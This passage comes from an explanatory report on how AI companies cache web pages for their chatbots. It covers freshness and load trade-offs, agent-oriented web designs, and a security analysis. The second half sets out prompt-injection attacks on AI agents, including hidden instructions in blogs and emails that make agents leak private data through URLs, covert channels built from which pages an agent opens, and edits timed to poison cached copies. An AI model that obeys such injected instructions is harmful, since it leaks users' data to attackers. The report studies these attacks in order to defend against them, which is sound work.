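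One reason may be that robots.txt only covers future visits, not pages a service has already stored. But OpenAI says that if a site bans its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, ChatGPT's search answers will show the site only as a link, and that the change takes about 24 hours. Two weeks after the ban, Seiden and colleagues still got facts from ChatGPT that only OAI-SearchBot had fetched. Perhaps the crawler had not returned to such obscure sites to read the updated robots.txt, or OpenAI's system worked differently when the researchers ran their queries in March and April 2026.

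Duck.ai, DuckDuckGo's chatbot, stopped returning content in both groups. The researchers infer from this that it respects such signals. For the offline sites, though, the reason might just be that it doesn't keep pages for a week.

The experiment used small sites with no other coverage online, and its prompts urged the chatbots to find anything they could, so ordinary questions may bring up old content less often. The researchers banned the bots only after the bots had visited, so the results don't show whether a ban from the start would have kept the pages out.

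### Load against freshness

A longer storage time saves requests but makes more answers outdated. The following calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from these studies. It assumes that questions about a page arrive at random, that all users share one copy, and that the service downloads the page when it has no copy and then keeps it for a fixed time. It also assumes that new questions don't extend that time, which matches what Chen and colleagues found for OpenAI and xAI.

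Let *L* be the average number of questions per hour and *T* the number of hours for which the service keeps a copy. One question causes a download, and the copy then answers *LT* more questions on average before it expires. The share of questions answered from the copy is therefore

*LT* / (1 + *LT*).

If the service keeps a page for half an hour and gets ten questions an hour about it, it answers 5/6 of them, or 83%, from the stored copy. With one question every ten hours, the share is only 5%, because the copy has nearly always expired before anybody asks again.

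To estimate how many answers are stale, assume that the page also changes at random, on average *c* times per hour. A copy that is *a* hours old is then out of date with probability 1 − *e*^(−*ca*). Averaged over the life of the copy, and counting the first answer as fresh, the stale share of all answers is

*L* × [*T* − (1 − *e*^(−*cT*)) / *c*] / (1 + *LT*).

The table shows the results for a page that changes once an hour on average.

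| Questions | Copy kept for | Answered from the copy | Downloads per day | Stale answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per hour | 30 minutes | 83% | 40 | 18% |
| 10 per hour | 24 hours | 99.6% | 1 | 95% |
| 1 per 10 hours | 30 minutes | 5% | 2.3 | 1% |
| 1 per 10 hours | 24 hours | 71% | 0.7 | 68% |

Without storage, the busy page would need 240 downloads a day. Storing it for half an hour saves 200 of them. Storing it for a whole day saves another 39, but then nearly every answer comes from an outdated page. For the rarely read page, storing it for half an hour saves almost no downloads. AI crawlers put much of their load on websites by requesting rarely read pages, and storing pages this briefly would do little to reduce the load from similar requests by fetchers.

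How long a copy should last depends on the page. If the railway's luggage rules change once a month, a service can keep them for a day and only 1.6% of its answers will be stale, even with ten questions an hour. A list of free seats on a train would be useless long before the day was over. The railway knows how often each page changes and can use the Cache-Control header to say how long to keep it, but a service that keeps every page for the same length of time ignores that header.

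The calculation probably underestimates the share of stale answers in one respect, because people tend to ask about a page when something has just happened, which is also when the page is most likely to change. During a strike, the share could be well above 18%. On the other hand, the formula counts every change to a page, including many that don't affect the user's question.

How long a fetcher stores a page can also affect a site's traffic more than how many requests it sends per download. If users ask ten questions an hour about a page, a fetcher that sends six requests but keeps the page for 32 hours, roughly as xAI's does, makes about 4.5 requests a day. One that sends a single request and keeps the page for half an hour, like OpenAI's, makes 40. If users ask only one question every ten hours, the first fetcher makes more requests than the second, 3.4 a day compared with 2.3. xAI's repeated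 requests are therefore mainly a burden on sites with many pages that users rarely ask about.

These figures can't show how much load the existing stores save across the web. Estimating that would require data on how often different users ask about the same pages, which only the AI companies have.

### What a publisher and a user can find out

A publisher's log records when OpenAI's or Anthropic's fetcher downloaded a page, but not how many answers the company then wrote from that copy, because reusing it sends no request to the publisher's server. A download also doesn't prove that the user received the new version, since OpenAI's answers often still quoted the old one. xAI's requests are hard to identify in the log.

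Publishers can, however, copy the researchers' method. A railway could put a version number in the visible text of its timetable, change it with every update, and occasionally ask the main chatbots for it. The answers would show which version each chatbot is using and roughly how late its updates arrive, but the method would not let the railway delete an old copy.

Chatbot users see even less, because an answer doesn't state how old its source is, and a link to the page doesn't prove that the model read it. In Chen and colleagues' test of homepages, xAI attached a link to nearly every answer, including the 46% in which it said that it couldn't read the page. A mismatch between the answer and the live page doesn't prove that the source was stale, because the model may have misquoted a current page. The test ran into this problem with OpenAI, whose answers about the 90 homepages looked stale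 in ten cases. In nine others, the model got the page wrong when asked for a fresh copy and right when it could have used a stored one.

Developers who use Anthropic's API can see when the fetcher retrieved a page. Anthropic's documentation also lists a setting in newer versions, use_cache, that lets developers bypass the stored copy. Chen and colleagues found no equivalent for OpenAI or xAI.

Users can also get around stored pages without special access by adding a meaningless item, such as "?x=7", to the end of the address before giving it to the AI model. Most websites ignore such additions, but in the tests all three services treated the result as a new page and downloaded it. The CDN will usually treat the address as new too and pass the request on to the origin. The user then gets a fresh page, but this adds load that the two caches would otherwise have prevented.

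## What would a copy of the web made for agents look like?

AI companies currently store pages that websites made for people, then strip out whatever a model can't use. Several projects would instead prepare the content for agents in advance, as plain-text pages, searchable indexes or bulk downloads. Two research designs deliver single passages instead of whole pages, one from servers that publishers control and the other from a shared network of caches.

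### Plain-text pages

Markdown is plain text with a few symbols that mark headings, lists and links. Cloudflare's *Introducing Markdown for Agents* (12 February 2026) announced that the company's CDN would convert pages to Markdown for any agent that asks. The agent requests a page's normal address with the header "Accept: text/markdown". According to Cloudflare's product documentation, *Markdown for Agents*, the CDN fetches the HTML page from the origin, removes menus, footers, scripts and styles, and sends the rest as Markdown. A railway that uses Cloudflare would only have to switch the feature on.

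Cloudflare claims that converting its own launch post from HTML to Markdown cut it from 16,180 tokens to 3,150, or by about 80%. Cloudflare chose that page, but a large saving is plausible because so much HTML describes layout. The saving mainly benefits whoever pays for the model to read the page. The origin server still has to produce the full page, and caches store the Markdown and HTML versions separately, so the first agent to request a popular page in Markdown may not find it in the cache.

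Conversion also removes the two headers that let a client ask whether a page has changed, so an agent with an old Markdown copy has to download the whole page again to find out. This is odd, because Galilee, Papper and Galloni complain in another Cloudflare post, *Building an open Agentic Internet*, that well-behaved bots waste billions of requests on pages that haven't changed. Markdown reduces the work of reading those pages but doesn't prevent the wasted requests.

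The converted page keeps its JSON-LD descriptions, which the fetchers tested by Chen, Canini and colleagues dropped. A timetable that only JavaScript can display would probably still be missing, since Cloudflare directs developers to a separate service for pages that need a real browser. Unless the origin site states its own preference, the converted page also carries a signal that AI companies may use the content for training, so site owners should check this default.

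Both the site and the agent have to support Markdown, and few did in early 2026. Jesus and Morrison's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?* describes a Cloudflare scan of the 200,000 most visited domains, excluding categories such as ad servers. Only 3.9% returned Markdown on request, while 78% had a robots.txt file. Fewer than 15 sites had either of two newer files that list a site's tools and programming interfaces for agents. Cloudflare also tested seven agents in February, and only Claude Code, OpenCode and Cursor asked for Markdown by default.

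For the other agents, Cloudflare gives every page of its developer documentation a second address, ending in "/index.md", that always returns Markdown. The HTML version contains hidden instructions for AI agents to stop and use that address. This is awkward because an agent that resists prompt injection ought to ignore hidden instructions. The documentation also has llms.txt files, plain-text lists of pages with short descriptions. Jesus and Morrison claim that an agent used 31% fewer tokens on this documentation than it did on average on other large technical sites, and reached the correct answer 66% faster. The sites differ in much more than their format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the format's effect.

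Search Engine Journal reports that John Mueller of Google called serving Markdown to AI bots "a stupid idea" and questioned whether bots can parse the links. A second version of a site can also diverge from the first. Cloudflare already redirects training crawlers away from outdated documentation because the crawlers may miss the banner that warns human readers. That is helpful, but a site could use the same technique to show agents false content.

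### Searchable sites

An agent that can read Markdown still has to find the right page. Cloudflare's *An AI Index for all our customers* (2025) announced a private beta in which the company builds a search index for a customer's site. Agents can query the index through a search API or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The site owner controls the index and can charge for access.

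A related Cloudflare product, AI Search, is already available to any public site. According to InfoQ (2026), a single command sets it up to crawl a site, index the text by meaning and answer queries. It covers Cloudflare's documentation and several software projects, including Astro and Vite, and one query can search them all. Cloudflare says the crawler identifies itself by name and follows robots.txt. If AI companies used such an index, one crawler could replace many. But the index is only as current as its last crawl, and it saves no crawling if the companies keep sending their own crawlers.

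Without a common standard, agents would also need to learn a different interface for each provider. In *AI Discovery and Retrieval Endpoint (AIDRE)*, Batum (2026) proposes a standard that includes a file describing what a site offers and how agents can search it by meaning. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the organisation that sets internet standards. It expires on 8 October 2026 unless renewed.

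### Bulk releases

Some services let a company get all of a site's content without searching or requesting each page separately. PPC Land reports that AI Index includes a bulk interface that lets an AI company take in a site's content in a single operation, and a subscription that sends it updates. Wikimedia likewise offers structured datasets and paid feeds.

Suppose, for illustration, that five AI companies each crawl a site of 100,000 pages once a month, and 2% of the pages change each month. The site serves 500,000 page requests a month. With a bulk release, each company downloads everything once and then receives only the 2,000 changed pages each month, or 10,000 updates a month across all five. Bulk releases suit training crawlers because they avoid repeated downloads of unchanged pages, and they also cover rarely read pages.

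A fetcher could use the same data. If an AI company holds a current copy of Wikipedia, it can answer a question about an obscure article without sending Wikimedia a request. This works only if the feed updates quickly enough for the question and the company uses it. A bulk release doesn't stop anyone from crawling the site. It is also much less useful for a shop or a railway, where prices and seat availability change all day and no outside company needs every combination of them.

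### Passages from the publisher's own server

*From Crawled to Published* (Chen, Bilal and colleagues, 2025) proposes AISTRAL, a system in which the content stays with the publisher and agents ask for the parts they need. It develops an idea from *Toward an AI-Native Internet* (Bilal, Qazi and Canini, 2025).

The railway would have a second server for agents alongside its website, called the "Agentic Twin", which the railway or a CDN company would host. This server splits the railway's pages into passages and computes an embedding for each one, which is a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. Texts about the same thing get similar lists. A directory called the resolver stores a short summary of each document and the address of the server that holds it. The resolver is modeled on DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses.

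When a passenger asks whether a folding bicycle needs its own ticket, the agent sends the question to the resolver, which returns the addresses of servers that probably cover the subject. The agent then sends the question to those servers and writes its answer from the best-matching passages each returns. Microsoft's NLWeb already lets a website answer questions in ordinary language, but the agent has to know which site to ask, and the resolver would find that site.

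The passages come from the railway's own server, so they can be as current as the railway keeps them. The summaries in the resolver can still go out of date, and the researchers leave rules for updating and deleting entries to future work. Crawling is still needed, because the resolver sends a crawler to the publishers' servers to write the summaries.

Chen, Bilal and colleagues tested a prototype of AISTRAL with ten servers, using 100 questions from each of three collections. For comparison, they built a central index, dividing the text the same way and using the same models. The two were about equally accurate on Wikipedia questions, but AISTRAL was three to four times as accurate on questions about companies' financial filings. The filings contain nearly identical tables, so the right passage is hard to find in one large index, while AISTRAL first narrows the search to a few servers. A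 central index could also narrow its search by company, so the result is better evidence for narrowing the search than for putting publishers in charge of it.

AISTRAL also transferred 2.9 to 41 times less data per question than a model that searched the public web. The comparison favors AISTRAL because the researchers had loaded every document needed for the answers onto its servers, while the other model had to find its own sources. On the filings, the model searching the web also lost points for defensible answers, such as a company's original figure where the test's answer was a later correction.

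Sending less data may not reduce publishers' work. The resolver could return up to half of the ten servers for each part of a question, so a three-part question could trigger 15 searches, some on servers with nothing relevant. On the real web the resolver would have to be far more selective, and the researchers did not test how its accuracy changes as the number of servers grows. They suggest caching popular content centrally, which would reduce both the publishers' work and the delay from querying the resolver before the publishers.

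### A search that never comes back empty

*Semantics Delivery Network* (Hua and Xiao, 2026), a paper for a November 2026 networking workshop, proposes that a content delivery network (CDN) deliver the passages. Websites would sign up and specify how the network may transform their content. The network would fetch each page, clean it and store it as small blocks labelled with their source and version. An agent would send its question to the nearest caching server, which would return the best passages from across the participating sites. That server would hold the most popular content, and larger regional servers would hold the rest. AI companies would share the fetching and cleaning but could rank the passages by their own methods.

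An ordinary cache looks up an exact address, so it can detect when a page is missing. A search by meaning compares the question with the stored passages and returns the *k* best matches, however poor they are, so a miss can look to the agent like a normal result. If a passenger asks about tomorrow's strike and the cache has nothing on it, the search might return last year's strike notice and the refund terms.

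The network therefore has to estimate whether something is missing. Let *C* be the passages in the cache, *N* the fresh passages that an outside search would add, and *T* the best *k* passages from a collection. In this notation, the rule that Hua and Xiao propose counts a question as a miss if

*P*(*T*(*C* ∪ *N*) ≠ *T*(*C*)) > *τ*.

The left side is the estimated probability that the outside search would change the result, and *τ* is a threshold the operator sets. The network can't determine *N* without doing the search, so it must rely on indirect signs. It could check whether the scores are unusually low, whether the passages fit together, how old they are, whether the regional server finds better ones, and whether a model rates them sufficient to answer the question.

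If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the network queries an ordinary search engine, discards results from sites that haven't signed up, and fetches whatever it lacks from the rest. A low threshold sends many questions to outside search and brings back much of the load the cache should remove, while a high one means passengers may get last year's strike notice as if it were current. Hua and Xiao describe balancing the two as an open problem. If only the union's website announces the strike and the union hasn't signed up, the network can't deliver the announcement at any threshold.

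Keeping passages fresh is difficult for similar reasons. The network could give each block an expiry time. It could also update related passages whenever it has to fetch a page again to answer a question, but this would help popular content most, and a rarely requested passage might never be refreshed this way. News and prices change too quickly to stay in the cache for long.

### How much of a page does an agent use?

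To measure the possible saving, Hua and Xiao sent 100 questions to a search engine and processed the top five pages for each. Half the questions came from a public collection of real search queries, and they wrote or selected the others to cover ten categories. In the median case, the model used 7.1 KB of selected passages. Getting those passages from plain HTML meant processing 761 KB, or 107 times their size. Loading the pages in a full browser, with images and scripts, took 18.1 MB, or 2,532 times the size of the passages.

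The larger ratio overstates the traffic because it counts the data after decompression. The browser received 5.75 MB over the network, roughly 800 times what the model used. Much of that would be images and scripts, which CDNs can often cache well. The plain HTML figure is probably a better estimate of how much data today's fetchers waste, since they don't appear to run JavaScript.

That cheaper method often fails. At least 39% of the 500 pages lost more than half of their text without JavaScript, and about 19% blocked the bot. A full browser also fails on many pages. In a separate test, Cloudflare's browser service produced usable text for at most 75% of 1,430 search results. Every AI company that prepares pages for itself runs into these failures separately. But a site that has signed up with a delivery network has no reason to block that network.

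The researchers also studied how often an agent needs the same passages again. They ran Search-R1, a research agent built on a small language model, over a fixed copy of Wikipedia with 21 million passages. After the first search in a task, 30.5% of its searches were exact repeats. Excluding these repeats, 32–55% of the passages that a new search returned had already come up in the same task. On a collection of ordinary web pages, the share was 63–79%.

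These figures seem to contradict the model on Cloudflare's blog, in which 70–100% of the pages in each round of an agent's research were new. Both can be right because the agents and collections differ, but neither range describes agents in general. Repetition within one task is also the easiest kind to handle without a new network, because the agent has already read those passages and could keep them.

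In a simulation based on the same searches, a 1.34 MB cache of passages answered 73.8% of requests for passages. A cache of whole articles needed about 100 MB to do as well. With caches of equal size, the passage cache fetched 13 to 41 times less data from the origin. That reduction assumes the origin can send a passage by itself. Most origins today can only send whole pages, so they would still have to send the whole page the first time.

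The larger benefit would come from different users needing the same passages, but the evidence for this overlap is weaker. Ten domains supplied 34% of the search results in the researchers' live data, but users may want different pages from those domains. In a model based on assumed demand, 50 AI companies or other clients sharing the network would do about a sixth of the fetching and processing they would do separately.

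In the Wikipedia tests, serving passages improved accuracy only slightly, to 45.6% from 42.7% for a system that downloaded ten pages and picked passages from them. With a better ranking model, the scores were 50.0% and 49.3%. Passages had a clearer advantage on noisier web content when the model could read only a limited amount of text. The main benefit of passages is therefore the reduction in data transfer, since the page-based system moved about 1,200 times more data.

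An agent that never sees the page also has to trust whoever selected the passages. The operator could leave out inconvenient passages or favour sites that pay it. Cryptographic proofs could show that a search was done honestly, but Hua and Xiao cite a method that takes 0.8 to 2 seconds per query. They suggest checking only some of the answers.

### Separate channels for agents

Any of these designs works better if websites can tell agents from people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes agent channels, which would carry agents' traffic separately from other traffic. A channel could be a special interface for agents, or have its own block of internet addresses or its own routing. Stricter rate limits on the human channel than on the agent channel would encourage agents to use the right one.

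An agent channel could lead to a copy of a website, though it isn't one itself. It also gives a site more control in an emergency. If malicious text spread from agent to agent, a railway could shut the agent channel while people kept buying tickets. But some agents will stay outside the channel. When Chan and colleagues wrote, agents had a reason to switch because they struggled with websites designed for people, but the paper warned that this reason could soon disappear. xAI's fetcher, which looks like an ordinary browser, shows how easily an agent can stay in the human channel.

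Bandara and colleagues add a way for agents to identify themselves, using headers on each request that name the agent, the person it represents and its purpose. A new file, agents.txt, would set different rules for different purposes, so the railway could allow a passenger's agent a few timetable requests a minute and restrict bulk collection. The agents' edition of a site would use a new format, ATML, with labels that show how much human supervision the content had. The labels should help agents avoid basing new text on unchecked text from other machines.

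An agent could lie in such headers. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard that Cloudflare supports, has bots sign their requests cryptographically so that a site can verify which bot is visiting. But a signature doesn't prove the bot's purpose, and naming the user in every request would harm privacy. Galilee and colleagues describe another scheme, PACT, in which a site that already knows a user can vouch for them anonymously on other sites.

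### Which design removes which load?

| Design | Load removed from the origin | Freshness | Rarely read pages | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown pages | Little, as it still produces every missed page | Same as the CDN's copy | Any page on a participating site | Yes, on 3.9% of sites scanned |
| Site search index | Repeated crawls, if AI companies use the index | Same as the last crawl | Pages the crawler has reached | Yes, through AI Search |
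| Bulk release with updates | Most crawling by companies that use it | Depends on the feed | Everything in the release | Yes, at Wikimedia |
| AISTRAL | Less data, but possibly more requests | Current passages, possibly old summaries | Available if the resolver finds the source | Ten-server prototype |
| Semantics Delivery Network | Possibly a lot for popular passages | Has to be estimated | Weak, because few requests refresh them | Preliminary tests and simulations |

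The designs that agents can use today help least with live questions, because Markdown mostly saves tokens and a bulk release mostly replaces training crawls. The passage-based designs are meant for live questions, but they need publishers, AI companies and network operators to join at about the same time. A publisher gains little from preparing passages that no agent requests, and AI companies have little reason to join a network that covers few publishers. A CDN could add a separate cache for AI traffic without this cooperation, but that cache would still deliver whole pages.

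## Which attacks does a stored page stop, and which does it leave open or add?

An agent that reads only stored pages, on a system that sends nothing to the outside web, cannot leak a user's data by opening an attacker's URL. An attacker can still mislead it with malicious text on a stored page. Storage also adds some new risks, since one bad copy can reach many users and outlast the original page.

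### How an address carries data out

A web address can contain data as well as a destination. Suppose a passenger's passport number appears earlier in a conversation, and an attacker has hidden instructions in a travel blog for the agent to open an address on the attacker's website with that number at the end. The attacker's server logs the full address, even if it returns an empty page. Sending private data to an attacker is called exfiltration. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the user may never notice, because the agent can make the request in the background when it loads an image or previews a link.

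*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) demonstrates this attack on an agent with access to private company data and a web search tool. When asked to summarise a manipulated blog post, the agent followed the post's hidden instructions, retrieved the company data and used the search tool to send it to a server the researchers controlled.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) measured how often a similar attack succeeds. They hid instructions in the titles, descriptions and snippets that software collects to preview a link. In 480 runs with an agent built on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, the attack worked about 89% of the time, and the agent's final answer could still look harmless. Larger commercial models probably resist better. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) claims that most such attacks on ChatGPT fail because the model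 refuses. But it also describes a malicious email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked in 50% of tests.

In OpenAI's analysis, these attacks need both a source and a sink. A source is a way to influence the agent, such as a web page or an email. A sink is something the agent can do that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as following a link. Serving stored pages can remove one important sink, but most of the sources remain.

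### Why an ordinary cache doesn't help

The page stores that AI companies already run don't prevent this kind of theft. Chen and colleagues found that the fetchers of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI download a page when they have no usable copy. The store almost certainly has no copy for an address that ends in somebody's passport number, so a fetcher with no other safeguard would send the request to the attacker, even if the store had copies for 99% of other requests.

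To stop the theft, the system needs to return an error when the store doesn't have a page, and never request that address from the outside web, even later. If the system put missing addresses on a list for its crawler to visit overnight, the attacker would still get the passport number within hours. Even looking up the name of the attacker's server can leak data if the agent has written the data into the name.

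With this rule in place, the theft fails even if the agent obeys the hidden text. When the agent requests the attacker's address, the software looks for it only in the store and finds nothing, so no request reaches the attacker's server. This is a big advantage over training the model to refuse, which works only if the model recognises the attack.

### Checking links against a public index

A store that never contacts the live web also cannot serve new or updated pages. As a compromise, OpenAI's link check, which it described in January 2026, lets ChatGPT load live pages but restricts which addresses it can open automatically.

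OpenAI gives two reasons why a simpler safeguard, a list of trusted websites, isn't enough. Many legitimate sites have redirects, addresses that immediately forward the visitor elsewhere, so a link can start on a trusted site and end on the attacker's. A strict list would also produce so many false alarms that people would learn to click through the warnings.

OpenAI instead checks the exact address. A separate crawler, without access to users' conversations or accounts, records public addresses in an index. If the address the agent is trying to open is in that index, the agent can load it automatically. Otherwise, the system directs the agent to try another website or shows the user a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation. An address with the passenger's passport number at the end shouldn't be in the index, because the crawler had no way to obtain the number.

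OpenAI took several years to address data theft through URLs, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security researcher's blog Embrace The Red. The researcher reported the problem in early 2023. OpenAI added a first check that December, but the researcher later found ways around it, and some products, including the macOS and iOS apps, lacked it altogether. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025. The researcher considers the current version a significant improvement, but warns that OpenAI's developers may still forget to apply it to new features.

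The check also leaves a narrower channel open. The agent can't write a secret into a new address, but it still contacts live servers, so an attacker who owns several indexed pages can see which ones it opens. Hidden text could tell the agent to open one page if the passenger has a booking and another if not. The attacker would then learn whether the passenger has a booking, even though both addresses are public.

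More pages allow more information to leak. If the attacker has *N* indexed pages and the agent opens *k* of them in an order that the attacker can observe, the requests can convey at most

*k* × log₂ *N*

bits. With 1,000 pages, one request conveys about 10 bits and three convey about 30, enough to distinguish a billion possibilities. This is an upper limit, because the agent would have to follow a complicated instruction without a mistake, and requests may arrive out of order. Embrace The Red writes that OpenAI's own technical paper acknowledges this weakness.

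The post suggests storing responses for a few minutes or preventing the agent from visiting the same address twice in one session. Either measure would stop repeated requests from reaching the attacker. But an attacker with many pages could avoid repeats, so limiting how many pages of one unfamiliar site an agent can open would probably be more effective. A system that answers only from a store doesn't leak information this way, because the attacker can't see which stored page the agent reads.

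The software developer Simon Willison describes a similar restriction that failed for another reason. A fetch tool blocked addresses that the model had made up but allowed links from pages it had already fetched. A researcher built a website that told the agent to identify its user by following a series of generated links. Each link came from a fetched page, so the tool allowed it, and the agent's choice of links could spell out the user's name. OpenAI's index should block links that a site generates on the spot, because its crawler would not have recorded them. It would not block links that the attacker had published early enough for the crawler to find.

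The link check also doesn't examine a page's current content, so a page that was harmless when the crawler recorded its address may contain malicious instructions by the time an agent loads it. OpenAI says the check doesn't guarantee trustworthy content and is only one of several layers of protection.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* for ChatGPT goes further and limits browsing to stored pages. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for business, education and healthcare plans. OpenAI described it as an optional setting for people at unusual risk, such as executives and security teams, and considered it unnecessary for most users. In June, the company began extending it to personal accounts and small businesses that manage their own subscriptions.

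In this mode, browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The mode also removes or restricts other features that could carry data out. ChatGPT can't retrieve images from the web, since loading an image also sends a request. OpenAI turns off agent mode and deep research, in which ChatGPT works through many sources to write a report. ChatGPT also can't download files for analysis, and users can't give network access to code it writes in its Canvas editor.

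With Lockdown Mode on, a passenger could still ask ChatGPT about luggage rules, but could not have it compare today's fares or buy a ticket. OpenAI's help page for the setting, *Lockdown Mode*, warns that search results may be limited, unavailable or stale. Users who need a live page can turn the mode off for a single chat, but they then lose its protection in that chat. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* calls the trade-off worthwhile for anyone who handles sensitive data in ChatGPT.

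Willison (2026) also welcomed Lockdown Mode. He uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an AI system that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Such a system is dangerous because the untrusted content can contain instructions to send out the private data. Lockdown Mode restricts the system's ability to send information out but leaves its access to private data in place, so the user can still upload private documents and ask ChatGPT to compare them with stored web pages.

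Private data can still leak through apps, which connect ChatGPT to outside services such as email and file storage. In workspaces run by an organisation, Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable all apps. OpenAI advises administrators to avoid app actions that write something where an attacker might see it. For example, an agent that can't open the attacker's website might still put the passport number in a document that the attacker can read. Reading from a trusted app is less risky, although the app can give the agent private data that an attacker wants.

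For personal accounts, the mode blocks both live access to outside services and actions that change something in an app when these conflict with its protections. It does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so anyone who uses both products has to set up the protection in each.

### Cached, live and indexed search in Codex

Codex answers web searches from OpenAI's index by default, but a developer can switch to live search or turn search off. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation and its settings guide, *Config basics*, both tell developers to treat even cached results as untrusted.

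Storing search results protects only the search tool. A coding agent also runs commands on a computer, and many ordinary commands can contact a server. Codex blocks network access for these commands by default, so cached search and the block together close both routes. If a developer allows network access, an injected instruction could make the agent send data through a command, even if every search result came from the store.

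When a developer gives Codex full access to the computer, web search switches to live results by default. The agent is therefore exposed to new malicious pages when it can do the most damage. A developer who wants full access with cached search should check the search setting separately.

The cloud version of Codex also protects the developer's secrets, such as passwords for other services, in a way that doesn't depend on stored pages. It can use the secrets and the network while it prepares the project, but it removes the secrets before the agent starts work. By default, the agent has no internet access. If the developer turns access on, an injected instruction could still make the agent leak the project's code, but not the removed secrets.

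Vaughan, citing OpenAI's changelog and the relevant code change in *Indexed Web Search*, reports that Codex version 0.142, released on 22 June 2026, added a third search mode, "indexed", which falls between cached and live. In it, searches return current results, but the agent can open only pages whose addresses OpenAI's server has approved. Users can't add addresses to the approved list, but they can set their own list of allowed websites, and the agent then opens a page only if both lists permit it.

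Indexed mode would suit a developer who needs to know about a software release from yesterday. But the agent would read current search snippets, which Vaughan acknowledges can contain malicious instructions, and the attack by Lan and colleagues worked with this kind of preview text. If the mode loads approved pages live, as Vaughan's description suggests, it also has the weaknesses of the link check, because a page can change after approval and its owner can see the visit.

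The four arrangements protect against different parts of an attack.

| How the agent gets pages | Private data written into a new address | Information in the choice of page | Malicious text on a page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live, no restrictions | Reaches the attacker | Reaches the attacker | Current text reaches the agent |
| Store that downloads missing pages | Reaches the attacker | Reaches the attacker if there is no usable copy | Current or old text reaches the agent |
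| Live, approved addresses only | Software blocks it or warns the user | Reaches the attacker | Current text reaches the agent |
| Store only | Never leaves the network | Never leaves the network | Old text reaches the agent |

### What an injected instruction can still do

According to OpenAI's help page, malicious text in a cached page can still affect ChatGPT's behaviour and the accuracy of its answers. For example, a stored travel blog could contain instructions to recommend a fraudulent ticket shop. This attack could work without any request from the agent, because the user might visit the shop after reading the recommendation.

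An injected instruction might also make the agent's answer include a link to the attacker's site that contains private information. Normally the data would leak only if the user clicked the link. But the security company PromptArmor found that messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram can leak it without a click, because they automatically load links to show a preview. The app makes this request, so the data can leak even if the agent read only stored pages. Turning off previews prevents this, but the user can still click the link.

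Malicious instructions can also come from outside the web. *ShadowLeak*, a report by Radware, the security company that found the attack, describes an email that led ChatGPT's deep research agent to leak personal data. The email said that the data was public and that the agent's report would be deficient if it skipped the last step, a web request that sent the data out. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring only its own network would not have seen it. A store of clean web pages would not have removed the email, but a ban on live requests would have blocked the leak.

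Cached search can reduce the number of malicious pages that an agent reads. An attacker who puts up a page an hour before targeting somebody will probably be too late to get it into the index, and can't show different visitors different versions of a stored page. Vaughan also says that OpenAI sanitises the cached pages before the agent sees them. OpenAI doesn't promise this in its documentation, where it tells developers to distrust the results. A malicious page already in the index remains dangerous.

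OpenAI's announcement and help page for Lockdown Mode don't report how often attacks succeed with the mode on and off. A useful comparison would need to count leaks and misleading answers separately, because a single success rate, like the 89% for the small model, would combine them. Leaks through browsing should fall to zero if the software works as described, whatever the model does, but misleading answers may hardly fall if the malicious pages are in the index.

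### Edits timed to the snapshot

Storing pages also gives an attacker a reason to change a page just before it is copied. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described this attack on training data. Wikipedia regularly releases snapshots of its articles, and an attacker who can predict when the next snapshot will include an article can insert false text shortly beforehand. The snapshot keeps the false text even if volunteers remove it from the live article within minutes.

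When an AI service answers questions from a stored copy of a page, randomly timed vandalism affects its answers less often but for longer. Suppose the service refreshes its copy every 24 hours, and a vandal changes the live page for 15 minutes at a random time. There is about a 1% chance that the refresh falls within those 15 minutes, in which case the service uses the bad copy for the next 24 hours. On average, each such edit causes 15 minutes of bad answers, the same as if the service had read the page live.

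An attacker who knows when the copy is refreshed can time a 15-minute edit so that it stays in the copy for the full 24 hours, 96 times as long as with live reading. If the edit lasts *d* hours and the copy lasts *T* hours, good timing increases the harm by a factor of *T*/*d* when *d* < *T*. Refreshing at unpredictable times would remove much of this advantage without adding load.

On a shared store, the attacker may not need to predict when a page will be refreshed. If the store has no usable copy, any user's question about the page makes the service download it. An attacker could edit a rarely read page and ask an AI model about it, so that the edited version is stored for the next user. Chen and colleagues studied how the services behave rather than their security and did not test this attack, but the sharing they found suggests it could work.

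### Malicious text that outlives its removal

If hackers insert an instruction into the railway's luggage page and the railway deletes it an hour later, agents that read the live page after that are safe from it. But a service that stored the page during that hour may keep giving the instruction to its agents until the copy expires, which can take days. The railway can't delete the copy itself.

Storage can also help if the service downloaded the page before the hackers changed it, because its agents then read the clean version. Once the AI company learns of the attack, it can delete the single stored copy, which protects every user who would have received it.

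The company could also scan each page for injected instructions before adding it to the store, when it would have more time than during a live visit. OpenAI says that filters in general don't usually catch fully developed attacks, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. Scanning is still worth doing for crude attacks, but it doesn't make the store trustworthy.

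An attacker could also exploit stored errors. Anthropic's fetcher is slow to retry failed pages, so someone who overloaded a competitor's server for a minute and asked Claude about the server's pages in that time might keep those pages out of answers for hours. Chen and colleagues caused errors only on their own servers and did not observe such an attack.

### Poisoned caches and altered replays

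In web cache poisoning, an attacker gets a cache to store a harmful response and serve it to other visitors. A cache normally identifies a page by its address and perhaps a few headers, but the website may also use other parts of the request to build the page. If the attacker puts a harmful value in one of those parts, the website may include it in the page. The cache then stores that page under its normal address and serves it to the next person who requests that address.

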